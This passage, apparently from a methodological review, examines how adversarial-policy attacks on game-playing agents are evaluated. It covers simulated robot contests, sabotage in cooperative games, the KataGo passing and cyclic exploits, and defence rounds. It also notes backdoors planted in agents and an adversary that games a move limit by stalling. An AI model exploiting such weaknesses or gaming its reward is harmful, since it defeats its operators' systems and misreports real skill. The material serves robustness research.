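| 2023 | 60% | 84% | 47% | 57% |
| 2025 | 51% | 85% | 68% | 91% |

In You Shall Not Pass, both new attacks only match what the old attack achieved in its original study. In Kick and Defend, the 2025 rerun of the old attack did better than the new attack from 2023. Selection may explain some of the disagreement, since the 86% comes from the best of five adversaries. The victims, software and settings may also have differed. Each study is still evidence that its new attack beat its own rerun of the old one, but the sizes of the improvements are a poor measure of how much stronger the new algorithms are.

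Another comparison raises the same doubt. Jiang and colleagues also reran a 2021 attack that increases the adversary's reward while reducing the victim's, and it won 74% of the time in You Shall Not Pass. Zheng and colleagues point out that this attack is equivalent to the 2019 one in a zero-sum game. If that applies here, two versions of the same attack scored 23 points apart (74% against 51%).

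The new adversaries may not be exploiting the same weakness either. Zheng and colleagues say theirs learned a natural blocking skill, intercepting the runner instead of collapsing in front of it, so their 84% might partly reflect good blocking. Playing the adversary against a blinded runner would help to distinguish good blocking from exploiting a weakness, as it did in 2019.

Zheng and colleagues note that results vary widely between seeds, but consider this unimportant in practice because an attacker can train several adversaries and use the best. This reasoning does not help readers judge which of two algorithms is better.

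Recent papers still leave out much of what a reader needs. In their main text, Jiang and colleagues report one win rate per contest, without the number of seeds or games, an interval, or separate results for each victim, although the attack is supposed to tailor its reward to each victim. They also call the attack black-box, but the adversary can see the victim's observations, and the training procedure replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones to find the moments when a mistake does the most harm. An attacker who can replace the victim's actions has more than black-box access, at least during training. Without these replacements, the win rates were about four to five points lower.

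Another test in the same paper shows why reports must state the baseline explicitly. When the victims played without interference, they failed in 65% of sumo games and 52% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The main text does not identify their opponent. If it was an ordinary opponent, the new adversary's 65% in sumo was no better than no attack, and the 2019 attack's 51% in You Shall Not Pass was slightly worse.

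Two papers use related set-ups for other purposes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a defence against backdoors, which are faults that someone plants in an agent and can later trigger. Its victims play You Shall Not Pass, sumo and similar contests, and the backdoor makes them fail when the opponent makes a certain movement. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), the attackers and defenders are coding agents that revise a robot's software, so they are not adversarial policies in the strict sense. Its reporting is still clearer than in most work on trained adversaries. The paper states that each configuration had a single run, and its humanoid experiment includes trials with no attack or defence, with the defence alone and with the attack alone. It excludes from scoring any attack that does no harm by itself. This is sensible for judging a defence, because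 surviving a harmless attack doesn't show that the defence works, but it would inflate an estimate of how often attacks work.

### Defining success when the game is not zero-sum

An adversary in a zero-sum game can only hurt the victim by doing well itself, but in a cooperative game it can hurt the victim by refusing to play. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. The adversary acts against its own interest in the underlying game because the attacker rewards it for lowering the victim's score.

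They demonstrated the problem in a game where two agents collect coins and earn a reward when their coins match in colour. In the ordinary attack, the adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero, including victims that had scored 0.98 in training. Any victim would have scored zero with such a partner, so the zeros contain no information about the victims.

Their remedy is to admit an adversary's policy only if it is the best policy for the adversary's own score alongside at least one possible partner. Refusing to collect coins fails this test because it is not the best choice with any partner. In a zero-sum game, the restriction does not rule out the strongest attack. The adversary that hurts the victim most also scores highest against it, so the victim serves as the required partner.

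To train such an adversary, Lauffer and colleagues add a partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to play so that the adversary picks up habits that work badly with the victim. After training, the attacker discards the manipulator and pairs the adversary with the victim.

They tried this on a victim from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes for a shared score. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The victim relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Anticlockwise movement is reasonable with a partner that does the same, so this is a real weakness in the victim.

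Even with sabotage excluded, the attacker's objective affects which victims look weak. In the coin game, a victim trained by self-play scored 0.96 against an adversary whose objective was to minimise its score. The same victim scored only 0.16 under a second attack, which was designed to find adversaries with which the victim did badly but another fixed agent did well. A victim trained to withstand the second kind of attack scored 0.85 under the first attack and 0.84 under the second. Both attacks were meant to produce only admissible adversaries, so the 0.16 shows that the first attack had failed to find a much more damaging adversary, and that the self-play victim's 0.96 was not evidence of robustness.

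Driving has the same difficulty as the coin game. Gleave and colleagues excluded it from their study because even the best possible driver may be exploitable by another road user. If an adversary rams the victim, the crash may not be evidence of how well the victim drives. Some researchers define success by what happens to the victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning*, the adversaries succeed when the victim fails its mission, and their reward can include damage and delay. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand disturbances, rewards the attacker for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the robot's score. These definitions show what went wrong, but not whether the victim could have avoided it.

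A report on such a game therefore has to show that the victim could have succeeded. The simplest evidence is another agent that completes the task in the presence of the same adversary. The report also needs controls that act at random. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* observes that making just one member of a cooperative team act at random can greatly increase failures, so only damage beyond that level can be attributed to a saboteur's training. The paper's own adversaries are not on the team, and they cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8% in a battle with eight soldiers on each side. The table with that result compares the attack only with no attack. Adding bystanders that move at random would show how much of the drop came from what the adversaries had learned and how much from the presence of extra agents.

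## The KataGo attack: access, search settings and compute

Training an adversary against the simulated robots took about eight hours on four processor cores. The strongest adversary against KataGo, an open-source Go program that normally plays better than any human, took the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor. This adversary's win rate depends on how many positions each player examines before it moves, a setting that the robots did not have.

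In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or passing. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who holds more of the board wins.

Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat KataGo. In the passing attack, the adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, and KataGo passes before it has captured them. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could not lose. A new adversary, trained against the patched program, learned the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and leaves it open to capture.

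### Visits and playing strength

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. Without search, KataGo plays directly from the move probabilities. With search, it builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per visit. To decide which line to extend, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

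score = average win estimate after the move + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that continued with this move, and α is a constant. The average favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves with a high p that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the rule and favours moves that look worst for KataGo.

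Because the formula multiplies by p, a search with few visits may never try a reply that the network rates as unlikely. Extra visits correct many of these oversights. In one test, the strongest KataGo network of the time, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against a much older KataGo network that made 1,600 visits per move. A report therefore needs to state both the network and the number of visits to identify the victim.

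Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's strength in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of games. They rate the network at about 2,738 without search, 3,063 with eight visits and 4,500 with 512. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time, and they consider KataGo superhuman at 128 visits or more. Their estimates link results from matches between several programs, on the assumption that if A outplays B and B outplays C, A will outplay C by a predictable margin. The attack shows that this assumption can fail.

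Verbal labels for playing strength are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues variously compare KataGo without search to a top-100 European player, a weak professional and top professionals. Another evaluator can, however, reproduce the number of visits.

### Gray-box access in practice

The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but could not use its weights. The weights are public, so the attackers imposed this restriction on themselves. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

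The adversary needs the victim's network for its own search. A program that trains by self-play can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary's network plays nothing like KataGo's, so Wang and colleagues changed the search to predict KataGo's replies in other ways:

| Search variant | How it predicts the victim's reply | Access | Extra cost |
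|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draws a move from the victim's network | Gray-box | Low |
| Improved sampling | Does the same, averaging over rotated and reflected boards as KataGo does | Gray-box | Up to 8 times the cost of simulating the victim |
| Recursive | Runs the victim's own search at each of its turns | Gray-box | Multiplies the cost by the victim's visits |
| Victim model | Uses a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict its moves in these games | White-box | One more network to train |

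The sampling search almost exactly models a victim that does not search, but it underestimates one that does. The recursive search models both correctly if the attacker knows the victim's search settings. The choice of search therefore affects the access level as well as the win rate, and a reader could not tell which variant the attacker used from the general term "Monte Carlo tree search".

The attack also relied on networks that KataGo's developers publish from every stage of its training, which the gray-box label does not cover. Wang and colleagues used these networks as practice opponents. An adversary that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong victim, and the chess attack by Timbers and colleagues failed for this reason. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem partly by reusing KataGo's training code, which also teaches a network to predict details such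 as who will own each point, so the adversary could learn something from lost games. They then used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims, each frozen.

For the passing attack, the curriculum had six KataGo networks, all without search, and the adversary advanced once it won more than half its games. The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The adversary began against a small early network and worked up to the strongest one, still without search. The attackers then raised the victim's visits in steps from 2 to 131,072, and in these stages the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

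An attacker with access only to the final KataGo network could vary the number of search visits it used, but could not begin training against earlier, weaker networks. The published result does not show how well such an attacker would do, so a report should list any earlier versions of the victim that the attacker used.

### Win rates and the settings behind them

| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
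|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Unpatched | No search | 99.9% |
| Passing | Unpatched | 8 | 15% with sampling search, 88% with recursive search |
| Cyclic | Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Cyclic | Unpatched | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The adversary won 99.9% of games when it used 600 search visits per move and KataGo used no search. This is strong evidence of a fault in KataGo's network, but not of a fault in KataGo as people normally run it, with search.

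When KataGo searched with eight visits, the same trained adversary won 15% of games using the sampling search and 88% using the recursive search. The sampling search predicts that KataGo will pass whenever its network favours passing, but even eight visits are often enough for KataGo to avoid that mistake. The recursive search reproduces those eight visits, so it can steer towards positions where KataGo will still pass. An evaluator who had tried only the sampling search would have reported that a little search mostly protects KataGo from this adversary.

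Using the recursive search, the cyclic adversary won all 90 games at each setting against victims with up to 128 visits. Beyond that, the search required too much compute. The adversary's results against stronger victims come from a less compute-intensive search, which treats KataGo as if it did not search, and might understate what a better-informed adversary could do.

An earlier version of the cyclic adversary won between 72% and 79.6% of games against the patched KataGo at 2,048 visits, depending on how many visits the adversary itself used. Visit counts are not comparable across search algorithms, because one visit in a recursive search can contain a whole search by the simulated victim. FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked, states on its web page *Pass attack* that the recursive result at eight visits took an adversary with only 200 visits, but each of those could take several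 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate against the unpatched program from 97.3% to 72%. The win rate fell from 82% at one million visits to 72% at ten million, but that is a difference of five games in 50 and could easily be chance.

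Those samples are small because the games are slow. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer, so KataGo's half of a 300-move game would last more than six days. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's search on 1,024 threads, according to FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, compared with one in most of their tests. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make KataGo weaker, because each thread selects its line before the others have finished theirs. The 72% was measured with 1,024 threads, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with the same number of visits in a single thread.

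The patch also had to be tested, since an adversary might exploit it instead of KataGo. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits, so the patch weakened it only slightly. The cyclic adversary did just as well against the unpatched program, which is more direct evidence that it wasn't exploiting the patch.

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, that worked only against the patched program. It learned to create a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The patched KataGo could not pass, so it had to move first and lose stones, while the unpatched KataGo passed and won. If the researchers had tested this adversary only against the patched program, they could have mistaken a flaw in their patch for a weakness in KataGo.

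Ordinary configuration options can also decide a result. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes a later adversary that won 91.5% of games against a victim with 512 visits. That adversary loses if the evaluator changes one default setting for passing. A report should therefore include the complete configuration file, or at least every setting that differs from the default.

### What the compute ratio measures

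Wang and colleagues estimate that the passing adversary took 20.4 Nvidia V100 GPU-days to train and the cyclic adversary 2,223.2. They trained on four kinds of GPU and converted the time on each to V100 days using the speed at which they measured it generating games. The cyclic adversary's total was about 1,305 A6000 days, each counted as 1.704 V100 days.

KataGo's own training cost needs more guesswork. Its developers documented 6,730 GPU-days for one long run, after which volunteers continued the training on their own computers. By the end, KataGo had trained on about 2.36 times as much data. Assuming that the later data cost at least as much to generate as the earlier data, the researchers scale the figure up to at least 15,881 GPU-days. This gives the two ratios:

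20.4 / 15,881 = 0.13%

2,223.2 / 15,881 = 14.0%

If KataGo used more compute than this minimum, the true ratios are lower. They could also be higher, because KataGo saves between 20% and 50% of the compute for a search by reusing stored results. If the volunteers' computers reused many more of these results than the developers' did, the estimate of KataGo's compute would be too high.

The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts games or compute. The cyclic adversary trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million. Its share of compute is much larger because its opponents searched so heavily late in the curriculum that each game required far more computation. A report that gave only the number of games would understate the attack's relative compute by a factor of about eight.

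The choice of comparison matters even more. An early KataGo network beat two other superhuman programs after 513 GPU-days of training. The cyclic adversary took over four times as much compute as that network, but 14% as much as the later network it attacked. The 14% figure therefore does not by itself show that beating KataGo took less compute than training a superhuman Go program.

A single total also hides how the attack improved with training. Earlier copies of the cyclic adversary gave these results against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits:

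| Attacker's GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The last 1,017 GPU-days added less than two percentage points at this setting, although they may have helped more against victims with more visits. An evaluator who stopped at a third of the budget would have found a much less reliable adversary. Publishing the whole curve lets another team judge how much compute it needs to repeat the attack and whether a failed attack stopped too early.

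The two GPU-day figures cover the strongest adversary of each kind. They leave out the adversary that exploited the patch, earlier experiments against another KataGo network, and any runs the researchers used to choose their settings. An outsider finding the weakness from scratch would also need compute for similar failed runs. The KataGo estimate is incomplete too, because it starts from what the developers call their third major run. A fair comparison would include exploratory runs for both the adversaries and KataGo, or for neither.

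The ratio also excludes the researchers' work in finding out why the passing attack worked, writing the patch and deciding to attack again. It excludes the computation used during play as well. An attacker with a small training budget could compensate with a huge search during each game, so the report also needs the adversary's visits and network size. Against strong victims, this adversary did not have the advantage in search or network size. It made 600 visits to KataGo's ten million, and each run of its network took about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's.

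### An exploit or a better player?

Training the adversary took more compute than training an early superhuman version of KataGo, so the adversary might have won just by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a program that won this way an attack, even if it had trained in a fraction of the time. To test whether it was simply better at Go, they looked for a player weaker than KataGo who could beat the adversary.

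That player was Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. FAR AI's *Human games* lists two games against each adversary, and he won all four. He beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the passing adversary by 314.5 and 253.5. A novice has no realistic chance against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so his wins suggest that the adversaries beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness in it, not by playing stronger Go.

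Two wins alone only show that the novice's win rate against an adversary is above about 16%, although the large margins make luck an unlikely explanation. Wang also helped build the adversary and knew how it played. The test would be more convincing with several amateurs who had never seen its games.

The researchers acknowledge another flaw in the test. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict Wang's replies, so it planned against the wrong opponent. They doubt that a more accurate model of Wang would have changed the result, because the adversary also did badly against KataGo networks it had not trained to beat. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test it.

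KataGo's win estimates are further evidence that the cyclic adversary exploits a specific fault. In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before it lost the ring. Against a stronger player, it would more likely have fallen behind gradually, and its estimate would have fallen too.

David Wu, who created KataGo, tested the cause more directly by editing positions that KataGo misjudged, as he reports in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He suggests that each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points. The network can add up this information to count the empty points around a chain of stones, but in a ring the information may circulate, so that the network counts the same points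 repeatedly. Wu is more than 70% confident in the general idea. Whether or not his explanation is right, the edited positions are good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement.

People can also use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public server, which was based on KataGo. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player win almost every time.

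Commenters on the essay disagreed about who deserves credit when strong humans beat the best Go programs this way. One thought it misleading to say that humans can beat them, since the strategy came from an algorithm that used 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The essay's author compared it to using a computer to prepare for a chess match, where the human still gets credit for the win. For an evaluation, it is more useful to separate the compute needed to find an exploit from the compute needed to use it. The cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days to find, but a strong player can now use it without any compute.

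### The scoring-rule dispute

The passing attack depends on how the game is scored. At the end of a Go game, human players agree which stones are dead (certain to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they can play on. Computer programs often use Tromp–Taylor rules instead, which require no agreement. Every stone left on the board counts as alive, and a player gets points for an empty area only if no enemy stone borders it. After both players pass, KataGo gets no points for most of its territory because the adversary's weak stones border it, and the adversary wins with the points from its one corner.

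Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online Go Server, one player wrote that the researchers had beaten the ruleset, not KataGo. KataGo had won easily under the rules that people use. Some critics also claimed that KataGo had trained under different rules, and that the attackers had therefore changed the game after KataGo had learned it.

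The objection to the ruleset is mistaken, because KataGo trained under many rulesets and its network receives the current rules as input. Wang and colleagues used a version of Tromp–Taylor that was included in this training, and they turned off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. This version automatically removes some dead stones, but only inside territory that the owner could not lose even by passing on every turn. The territory in these games does not meet that condition. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* (2022), one critic worked through this rule and withdrew the objection.

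A narrower objection remained, about the network's training. One of the researchers argued that KataGo's network had been trained to avoid this mistake, because it learns to imitate its own search, which can recognise the danger. A commenter replied that positions like the adversary's may have been too rare in training for the network to learn much about them. Wu estimated that games under the rules used in the evaluation made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, depending on which differences between rulesets matter.

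The researchers and their critics agreed that more search stops the passing attack. This supports the researchers' view that the attack exposes a real weakness in KataGo's network, because it shows that KataGo loses through a mistake under rules it can apply. The weakness has little effect on ordinary users, though, which supports the critics, because hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. Readers can judge this for themselves if the report gives the scoring rules and the number of visits.

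The cyclic attack answered the objection about rules, because the adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones on the board, which would count under any rules. The patched KataGo cannot lose by passing too early, and its games usually continue until neither player has anything left to contest. In the sample games that FAR AI lists at 4,096 visits, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points.

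The sequence is also a useful model for handling objections. The researchers removed the disputed feature from the victim and attacked again, using about a hundred times as much compute, rather than continuing to defend the passing attack.

### Headline win rates in successive versions

The attack's headline figure rose from over 50% to over 97% in less than a year:

| Version | Headline win rate | Attack | Victim's visits |
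|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, one workshop abstract | Over 50% | Passing | 64 |
| 2022, another workshop abstract | Over 80% | Passing | 64 |
| 2023, conference paper | Over 97% | Cyclic | 4,096 |

The last of the three figures belongs to a different adversary, facing a victim with 64 times as many visits, so the three do not show steady progress by one attack. That last figure comes from games against the unpatched KataGo, where the adversary won 97.3% of the time. It won 95.7% against the patched version that it had trained to beat. Choosing the unpatched version is reasonable because that is the program people use, but the abstract does not explain the choice.

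One workshop abstract for *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* claims a win rate of over 50% against a "near-superhuman" KataGo. In an abstract with the same title for another workshop, Wang, Gleave and colleagues claim over 80%, also against a near-superhuman victim. Neither abstract gives KataGo's number of visits. Synced's *Befuddling AI Go Systems* (2022), a news report on the paper, gives 64 visits for the first figure, and a project summary quoted by Online Go Server players gives 64 for the second. The abstracts also omit the adversary's search algorithm, visits and training time, so a reader cannot tell which of these accounts for the 30-point difference.

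Later evidence raises doubts about both figures. FAR AI now says the passing attack works only up to about eight visits, far below 64. Soon after the first version appeared, Wu also reported that he could not reproduce the result. He found that the network passed too early without search, but that even a tiny amount of search prevented this. According to a LessWrong commenter who relayed his findings, Wu thought the cause might be a bug in the part of KataGo that plays matches between two programs. The researchers ran most of their evaluation games with that part, in a modified copy of KataGo. These doubts show why a report should name the exact software version and the command that ran the games, although they don't prove that a bug produced the early figures.

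The result at ten million visits also changed between drafts of the 2023 paper, although the adversary's win rate stayed at 72%. In an earlier draft, the adversary won 18 of 25 games against KataGo with 40 search threads, and its training used 11.6% as much compute as KataGo's. In the final version, it won 36 of 50 games against KataGo with 1,024 threads, and the compute figure was 14.0%. The 95% interval for the earlier win rate runs from 51% to 88%, which is barely enough to establish that the adversary won more often than it lost. The lower limit rises to 57.5% in the final version, but KataGo was also searching with over 25 times as many threads.

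## Defended Go programs: failed attacks that later succeeded

KataGo's developer and the researchers who attacked the program have tried several ways to protect Go programs. Each defence stopped existing adversaries, but newly trained ones then beat the defended program. Wang and colleagues reported the defeats of 2022 and 2023. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports the later ones.

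| Defended program | Existing adversary's wins | Newly trained adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing patch, 2022 | 0 of 1,000 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo network of May 2023 | 0 of 50 at 32 visits, 0 of 400 at 1,600 visits | 188 of 400 (47%) at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo network of May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Transformer-based program, 2024 | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

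In every row, the failed test was a transfer attack, so it shows only that the defence stops that particular adversary. All the wins in the right-hand column came from adaptive attacks, which can look for a way around the defence.

The 2023 and transformer rows compare tests at different visit counts. In both rows, the new adversary faced far more search than the old one, so the comparison understates how much the new training helped. An adversary that lost all 400 games at 1,600 visits would hardly have done better at 4,096. If the old adversary had instead failed at 4,096 visits and the new one had won at 32, the difference in search could have explained the whole reversal.

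### The patch against passing

The passing adversary's 1,000 straight losses showed that the patch worked against it, but gave no warning of the cyclic attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried four scripted opponents, which follow fixed rules instead of learning. One played random moves around the edge of the board and won 45% of its games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo played black without search. None of the four did well against the patched program, even without search. An evaluator who stopped there would have had five failed attacks to report, but these were probably not independent pieces of evidence. The scripted opponents also passed whenever KataGo's pass let them end the game with a win, and the patch removed that opportunity.

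The amount of compute also mattered. The cyclic run took 164 GPU-days, about eight times the total used to train the passing adversary, to produce its first adversary that could beat the 2022 network even when that network played without search. A second attempt with only as much compute as the passing adversary would probably have failed, and the patch would have looked like a full repair.

### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

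From December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of empty points beside it. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary rarely won, even against KataGo without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,154.9 GPU-days against networks that had learned from these positions. The adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits (95% interval about 7% to 33%). It still captured a ring, but now in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. A 47% win rate does not establish a positive lower bound on exploitability, but it shows that KataGo had not learned to protect rings in general.

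The extra training lowered the adversary's win rate against the 2022 network from 97.3% to 55.8%. Adversaries can therefore get weaker against an older, undefended victim as they adapt to a new one. The researchers stopped training because of a conference deadline while the win rate against the new victim was still rising, so 47% was not the limit of the attack.

As KataGo's training continued, players contributed more cyclic positions, which raised the share of self-play games using such positions to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, the network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues beat the December network in two ways.

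The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It gets KataGo to place two stones where the adversary can capture them. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo would gain nothing from the sacrifice even if the rules allowed the recapture, and its network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. The attack loses most of its effect beyond about 1,024 visits.

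A second adversary still used rings. The researchers call it the continuous adversary because they kept updating its victim to KataGo's latest network. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 one. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

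Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tried to copy all three attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes his failures as well as his wins:

- He won with the gift attack when KataGo used one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.
- He won with the continuous adversary's attack at 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts.
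- He won with the larger ring at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

One recorded win shows that a person can carry out the attack. The failed attempts give a rough idea of how difficult it is, which a list of wins alone would not.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

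In each round, training the victim to beat a fixed adversary took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while training the adversary took between 238 and 1,195. The victim usually won more than 95% of games at 256 visits soon after its training began. Over nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282.

The final victim beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary, trained specifically against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Humans find the rings from different rounds much alike and equally easy to defend against. The victim seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

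When both sides used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 KataGo, playing normally, won 66% of games against the final victim, more than the adversary's 59%. The training had lowered the victim's ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points. Ordinary KataGo's win rate is therefore the tighter lower bound on the victim's exploitability at this setting. The adversary's wins still matter because they come from the weakness that the training was supposed to remove.

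The last adversary built on the training of all its predecessors, which an outside attacker would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate victims. One began from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the final victim. At 4,096 visits, its win rate levelled off at 4%. The other began from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

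These adversaries used 600 visits, so they might have beaten a victim using 512 only because they searched more. The researchers tested this by reducing the adversaries' search. The second adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600, and the two won some games even without search. The victim's smaller search budget therefore does not explain most of their success at 512 visits.

### Adversaries that stop improving

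In tests by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary from the nine rounds won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. The two new adversaries won 4% and 5% at that setting, and their training curves had gone flat. If the team had tested with only those two, they might naturally have concluded that the victim was nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

A flat training curve can mean that no better attack exists, or that the adversary has reached a local optimum, a strategy that is better than any slight variation of it but worse than some very different strategy. A flat curve can also be temporary. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues concluded that they could not predict whether more training would have made their 4% adversary succeed.

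The researchers also use local optima to explain an odd pattern in the nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. But the adversary from round nine beat every victim in the series, including these three, even at 4,096 visits. Winning strategies against the three victims therefore existed, and the earlier adversaries had not learned them. Without the round-nine result, it would have seemed that these victims had become robust and that later training had undone it. The researchers suspect that each of the earlier adversaries kept refining the first attack that partly worked.

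The round-nine wins prove that the three victims were beatable, but not that they were as easy to attack as the others. The successful adversary trained for 1,005 GPU-days, compared with 304 and 308 in rounds six and eight. It also built on everything learned before and used settings that had been corrected since the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues accept that the three victims may have needed more training to beat, but consider bad luck in the attackers' search equally plausible. The failure in round five is harder to attribute to a small budget, since that adversary had 862 GPU-days.

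Other runs show how much an attack's result depends on where and how it starts:

- In round four, the adversary won only 3% of games when the curriculum moved it to the full victim at 64 visits. When the researchers restarted this stage at four visits, it began to improve. They estimate that starting there would have saved 420 GPU-days.
- An adversary that began with the weights of KataGo's own 2022 network made no progress against that network over 50 million training steps, although it began as a far stronger Go player than the successful adversaries.
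- The adversary trained for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary, which had trained for 1,098 GPU-days against that network and its predecessors, won 27%.

In the last of these cases, a transfer attack did better than an adaptive one. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had converged on a narrow form of ring that was hard to improve. An adaptive attack is the right test of a defence, but a single adaptive run can miss a weakness that an adversary trained elsewhere can exploit. It is therefore worth playing every available adversary against a defended victim before reporting that an attack failed.

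Two faults in training could also have made the results misleading. KataGo played the adversary's training games with settings that made it weaker than in the evaluation games, and in one run the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation. The researchers changed KataGo's settings partway through several runs to reduce the gap.

The gift adversary had found a different shortcut, using repeated captures to drag out games until they reached the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. After the researchers began counting such games as losses, the share that hit the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero. Without these changes, they might have trained an adversary that was good at stalling but had no real attack.

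### Other Go programs

Wu's explanation for the misjudged rings depends on KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the main part of the network with a transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within a single layer. They trained the new program from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that at 65,536 visits it is slightly stronger than any human.

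The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's training took 2,632 GPU-days in total, almost five times as many as the transformer's. The result is still strong evidence that changing the architecture does not remove the weakness.

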